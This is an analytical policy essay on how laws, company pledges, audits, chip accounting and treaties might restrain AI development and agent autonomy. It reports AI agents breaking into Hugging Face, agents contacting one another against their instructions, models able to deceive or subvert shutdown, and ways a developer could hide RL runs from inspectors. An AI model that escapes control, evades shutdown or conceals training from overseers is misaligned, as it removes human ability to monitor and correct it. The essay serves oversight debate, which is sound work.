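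In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) interprets the call as an admission that nobody can now limit these abilities to benign actors.

Software makers can prepare for AI attacks by shortening the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. Working alone, the model turned them into attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Faster delivery helps against any attacker, whether the agent is open or closed, and whether or not a person is directing it.

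Restraint by the leading developers gives defenders time for this work. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared in August. A lag of a few months helps when defenders know what to repair and have the staff to do it. It helps much less with systems that take years to replace, such as the control equipment in a power station.

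## Laws, pacts and checks that could hold restraint in place

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly called for slower development, and some of their companies held work back. The year is an early test of how much restraint companies will accept when no law requires it. What they promised would mostly limit how fast AI improves, with very little to limit its agency.

### What companies promised and did

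In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but none took up the offer.

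On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this helped the letter attract support, because people could sign it without agreeing on when a slowdown should begin. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which committed neither to anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among developers that progress may soon need to slow but that no laboratory can risk slowing down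 alone.

OpenAI came closest to limiting agency. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused RL training and work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI briefly did roughly what Cohen and colleagues want the law to require, but it was responding to an accident and set no lasting rule. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

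On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in July could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
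- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" and proposed no policy of his own.

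Amodei's case for slowing down doesn't support forgoing agents. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little about alignment from them. Today's models can do both, and he wants an extra year or two to study them. A developer that stopped building agents would lose much of what he wants to study. Someone who favours non-agentic systems could answer that researchers already have plenty of agents to study, and that open models will remain available.

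President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to controls that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. These controls limit what agents do, but the accord sets no ceiling on their autonomy and no speed limit. It has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft's and Palantir's chief executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

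### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

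*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate is much shorter than six weeks because, even if Anthropic loses that time on one model, its smaller experiments and all the work at its rivals continue.

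Outsiders also have no way to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and the new date. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on 26 October, before its shares began trading. The blogger takes that as evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic still decides when its security is good enough to start, and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

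None of these measures makes a model less of an agent. The 14-day rule blocks one use of a new model, but during that time the model could still run for hours on a safety experiment with as much autonomy as before.

### What a longer wait would do

Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build more advanced ones, and to let an agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from feeding on itself too quickly.

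Making a company wait before it uses a new model for research would slow it most when the wait is long and each model speeds up research a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days, and each model makes its research 20% faster than the last one did. If the company uses the new model immediately, it does 144 days' worth of research at the old speed before the next model arrives. A 14-day wait reduces that to about 141, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 126. If each new model instead doubles the speed of research, the company does 240 days' worth without a wait. A 14-day wait cuts that by 6%, to 226, and a 90-day wait cuts it by almost 38%, to 150.

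The wait therefore has the largest effect when AI speeds up research the most. But even with the 90-day wait, the company does research faster than it did with the old model. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI similarly objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

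### Defining the danger by capability, use or design

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence instead. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* adds that the ban would extend to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Nobody could develop or deploy any of these systems, and work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal regulator had written its rules.

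This definition rests almost entirely on capability. It would treat a Scientist AI and an equally intelligent autonomous agent alike, so a developer would gain no legal advantage by choosing the less agentic design. The wording about easy modification is reasonable, since anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by running it in a loop, but it makes it even harder for a very capable predictor to escape the ban. The "broad range" test is also vague. Leading models already match skilled people at much of mathematics and programming, and a court would have to decide how many other fields are needed to meet the test.

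Cohen and colleagues would ban long-term planning agents, defining the danger mainly by a system's design. Amodei's waiting period begins when a model advances the frontier, but it restricts only one use of that model. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would instead make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

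| Proposal | What brings a system under it | What it restricts | Effect on a very capable predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability | Development and deployment | Banned |
| Ban on long-term planning agents | Design, above a capability threshold | Development | Allowed |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Capability, then use | Help in building successors | Same wait as an agent |
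| CLAIM Act draft | Harmful conduct | Nothing in advance | Liability only if it causes such harm |

Only the ban on long-term planning agents would clearly push developers towards systems that don't act. The CLAIM Act might do so indirectly, because a system that takes many actions has more chances to do something unlawful.

Rules about how AI systems are designed have a practical advantage because an inspector can examine how a developer trained a system without predicting everything it might do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. They fear that approvals would make it look safe for companies to continue as before. Inspecting training could still miss a system that became a long-term planner without anyone designing it to.

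The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the government shut models down. It would not limit how agentic models can be, since it applies only once a system has become dangerous. It would work only if officials knew about the danger and could reach the machines running the model. Before the July attack, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but misjudged an early alert. To stop them under the Act, an official would have had to see the same alert and judge it better. A shutdown order would do little about an open-weight model running on thousands of private computers.

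### Washington before and after the midterms

Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" at the signing of the "super intelligence" accord. He has also told AI companies to police themselves. By mid-September, House leaders, who control which bills reach a vote, had not taken up July's package of 11 AI bills.

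In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and from January they will be able to call hearings, demand documents and set the agenda. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence on the first day, and Casar agreed. An exit poll in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

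The Democratic majorities are still too small to pass most bills without Republican votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. On those early figures, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, while the National Law Review warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

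Measures to oversee AI companies have better prospects than measures to stop them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. None of these would cap AI systems' agency, but a later cap would need the same system of standards, audits and reports. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) still described such measures as hard to pass, with the president opposed to anything that might hold back the industry.

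Company lobbying may matter as much as the vote count. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals, but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now opposes broad limits on state laws and says he will make his five principles a priority. Bullock suggests writing them into a bill, which the new Congress will be able to do, and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

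### What counting chips can and cannot show

A law or pact would also need a way to catch violations, and a limit on agency is harder to check than a limit on size. An inspector who knows where the chips are and how much electricity they use has a good chance of noticing a large pretraining run.

RL leaves a less distinctive trace, because the chips do the same work when the model attempts a training task as when it answers a customer. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts for each one the model learns from. If generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6, generation uses 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%. The developer could run the generation at sites it has registered for serving customers.

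A data centre could help inspectors detect RL by logging which programs ran, how often the model's parameters changed and where its outputs went. A model that serves customers usually keeps the same parameters for weeks, while a model in RL receives new ones many times during a run, and its outputs go to a training program. An inspector could also compare the text a site produced with the text its customers paid for. A developer could make these signs harder to detect by saving up a month of attempts before training on them, though those attempts would then come from an outdated model.

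Checking whether a training run used long-horizon RL would require seeing its tasks and scoring code, because even complete workload records would not show what the run rewarded. The logs could look much alike for a run that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems and one that rewards profits after a simulated year in business. The length of each attempt is also a poor guide, since customers' coding agents work for hours too.

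Much of the technology for such checks is still immature. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call on the US government to speed up work on verification tools that parties who distrust each other could use. They are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but think governments should prepare for it now because nobody could improvise these tools in a crisis.

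### Embedded evaluators and incident reports

The strongest argument for embedded evaluators is that only someone inside the company can easily see the scoring code. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Evaluators could sample training tasks, interview the staff who wrote them and look for a reward that stands in for long-term success.

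Early results show that outside evaluation depends heavily on the terms of access. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic preparing the report that the company later redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that companies still decide whether to grant such access. Anthropic has since said that it will give six METR staff employee-like access. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting all the access this phrase implies, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

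It is also hard to keep evaluators independent of the companies they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it disclosed that one co-author of its Anthropic report had received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. It now requires people in that position to step aside. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A public inspectorate would not be paid by the companies it inspects, but it would need far more money than CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has now. A discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* puts CAISI's resources at $10 million.

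Evaluators can also miss a project that nobody tells them about. Chip counts would make one harder to hide, because someone would have to explain what any machines that were unaccounted for were doing. The two checks work best together because the count shows whether the company has declared all its computing, and the evaluators find out what the declared computing is for.

Incident reports come after a system has already done something wrong. They can reveal a dangerous degree of agency that nobody intended and that a review of the design could miss. But a company can report only what it notices. Under the White House accord, reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Senior House Democrats have asked that five frontier companies go further and tell Congress about misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

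The value of that deadline depends on what counts as an incident. If the message board that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June had counted, a report would have been due on 29 June, 12 days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If only a break-in counted, the 48 hours would have begun on 20 July, when the attack was already over. A useful rule would have to cover early signs, such as agents contacting one another against their instructions, even though most reports of such signs would lead to nothing.

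### Antitrust law and company pacts

Companies could try to agree on limits without waiting for Congress. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, though they rule agreements to limit output illegal whatever the reasons for them. A pact to stop developing and releasing products closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

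Felstead shows that legal risk rises with the strength of the pact. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a contract with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact but still links one company's output to another's test results. A formal pact between the companies carries the most risk. The commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pact credible are also the evidence a court would use to establish that the companies had an agreement.

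An agreement between AI companies to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence that competing on price would endanger the public. But David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies damaged their own position by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those.

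Bergmayer's distinction could favour limits on agency. A shared standard that agents must get a person's approval before deleting data would leave every company free to sell agents and compete on quality, whereas a pact never to sell autonomous agents would remove a product from the market. The standard would probably be easier to defend in court, though no court has ruled on either.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thought regulation combined with an exemption sounded like an attempt to keep rivals out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds past and present officials sceptical that safety work needs an exemption. Their main model, a 2014 policy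 on sharing information about cyber threats, doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The talks appear to be about cooperating on safety rather than a joint halt. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption would help companies warn one another about escaping agents but would not cover a pact to stop building them.

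AI companies already face legal risk over coordinated restraint. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. Hetzscholdt (2026) discusses the case in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust*. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused.

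A federal law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. State action might also help, because federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints that a state clearly adopts as its own policy and actively supervises, a doctrine that dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). A state that only approved a private pact would not meet that standard. State legislators have proposed Mutually Agreed Pacing, which, like the company plans, concerns speed.

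### Three precedents

Scientists and governments have held back other technologies, with mixed results. In 1972 countries agreed on a treaty banning biological weapons, three years after President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

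Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not reliably detect cheating, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that they might expose companies' secrets. Inspectors of AI training would face both problems, because a reinforcement learning run resembles ordinary use of a model and companies guard their methods. Restraint would also be harder for AI because governments and companies find agents useful every day, whereas armies gave up little of value with biological weapons, which are slow and hard to aim.

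Human embryo editing is a more encouraging case because the response to a violation strengthened the norm. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Other researchers condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime.

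The norm against embryo editing had several supports that restraint on AI agents lacks. Embryo editing needs a clinic, a medical team and willing parents, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. A violation also harms only a few people at first, so there is time to punish it before others follow. But a programmer working alone at home can turn an open model into an agent, and if a single system escaped control, punishment would come too late.

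Mirror life is the closest parallel to the choice about agency. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. They objected to creating an organism that could reproduce, but did not ask for an end to research on mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Supporters of non-agentic AI would similarly keep the intelligence and leave out the goals.

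Restraint on mirror life was easy because the scientists spoke early. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no company was selling one and no customer depended on one. Fully autonomous agents already had sellers and dependent customers before anyone proposed to ban them. It would be easier to stop a form of agency that nobody sells yet, such as a system that builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei says that AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should build such a system.

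### The United States and China

Both governments reacted coolly to Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei calls for cooperation but also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. He argues that the American lead gives the United States room to slow down. If both countries slow down while China alone is short of chips, Chinese officials can reasonably see the plan as a way to keep China behind.

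The two governments have nevertheless taken one concrete step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline is useful for keeping an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit training, autonomy or speed. If American AI agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Beijing might have suspected the US government, and a quick explanation could have calmed the dispute. But Washington can explain only what it knows, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible for the July incident.

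The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures to stop either from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale because it requires leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. This objection is strong for now, since Trump talks about AI as a race with a single winner.

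If the two countries did negotiate, they would find it easier to limit large training runs than to limit agency. Each could learn something about the other's data centres from satellite images, power use and chip sales. But checking training rewards would require inspectors inside each other's laboratories, which both treat as strategic assets. They could begin with measures that need less trust, such as promptly reporting escaped agents and sharing a list of early warning signs. A ban on long-horizon RL would have to wait until each could verify the other's compliance without learning how to build its models.
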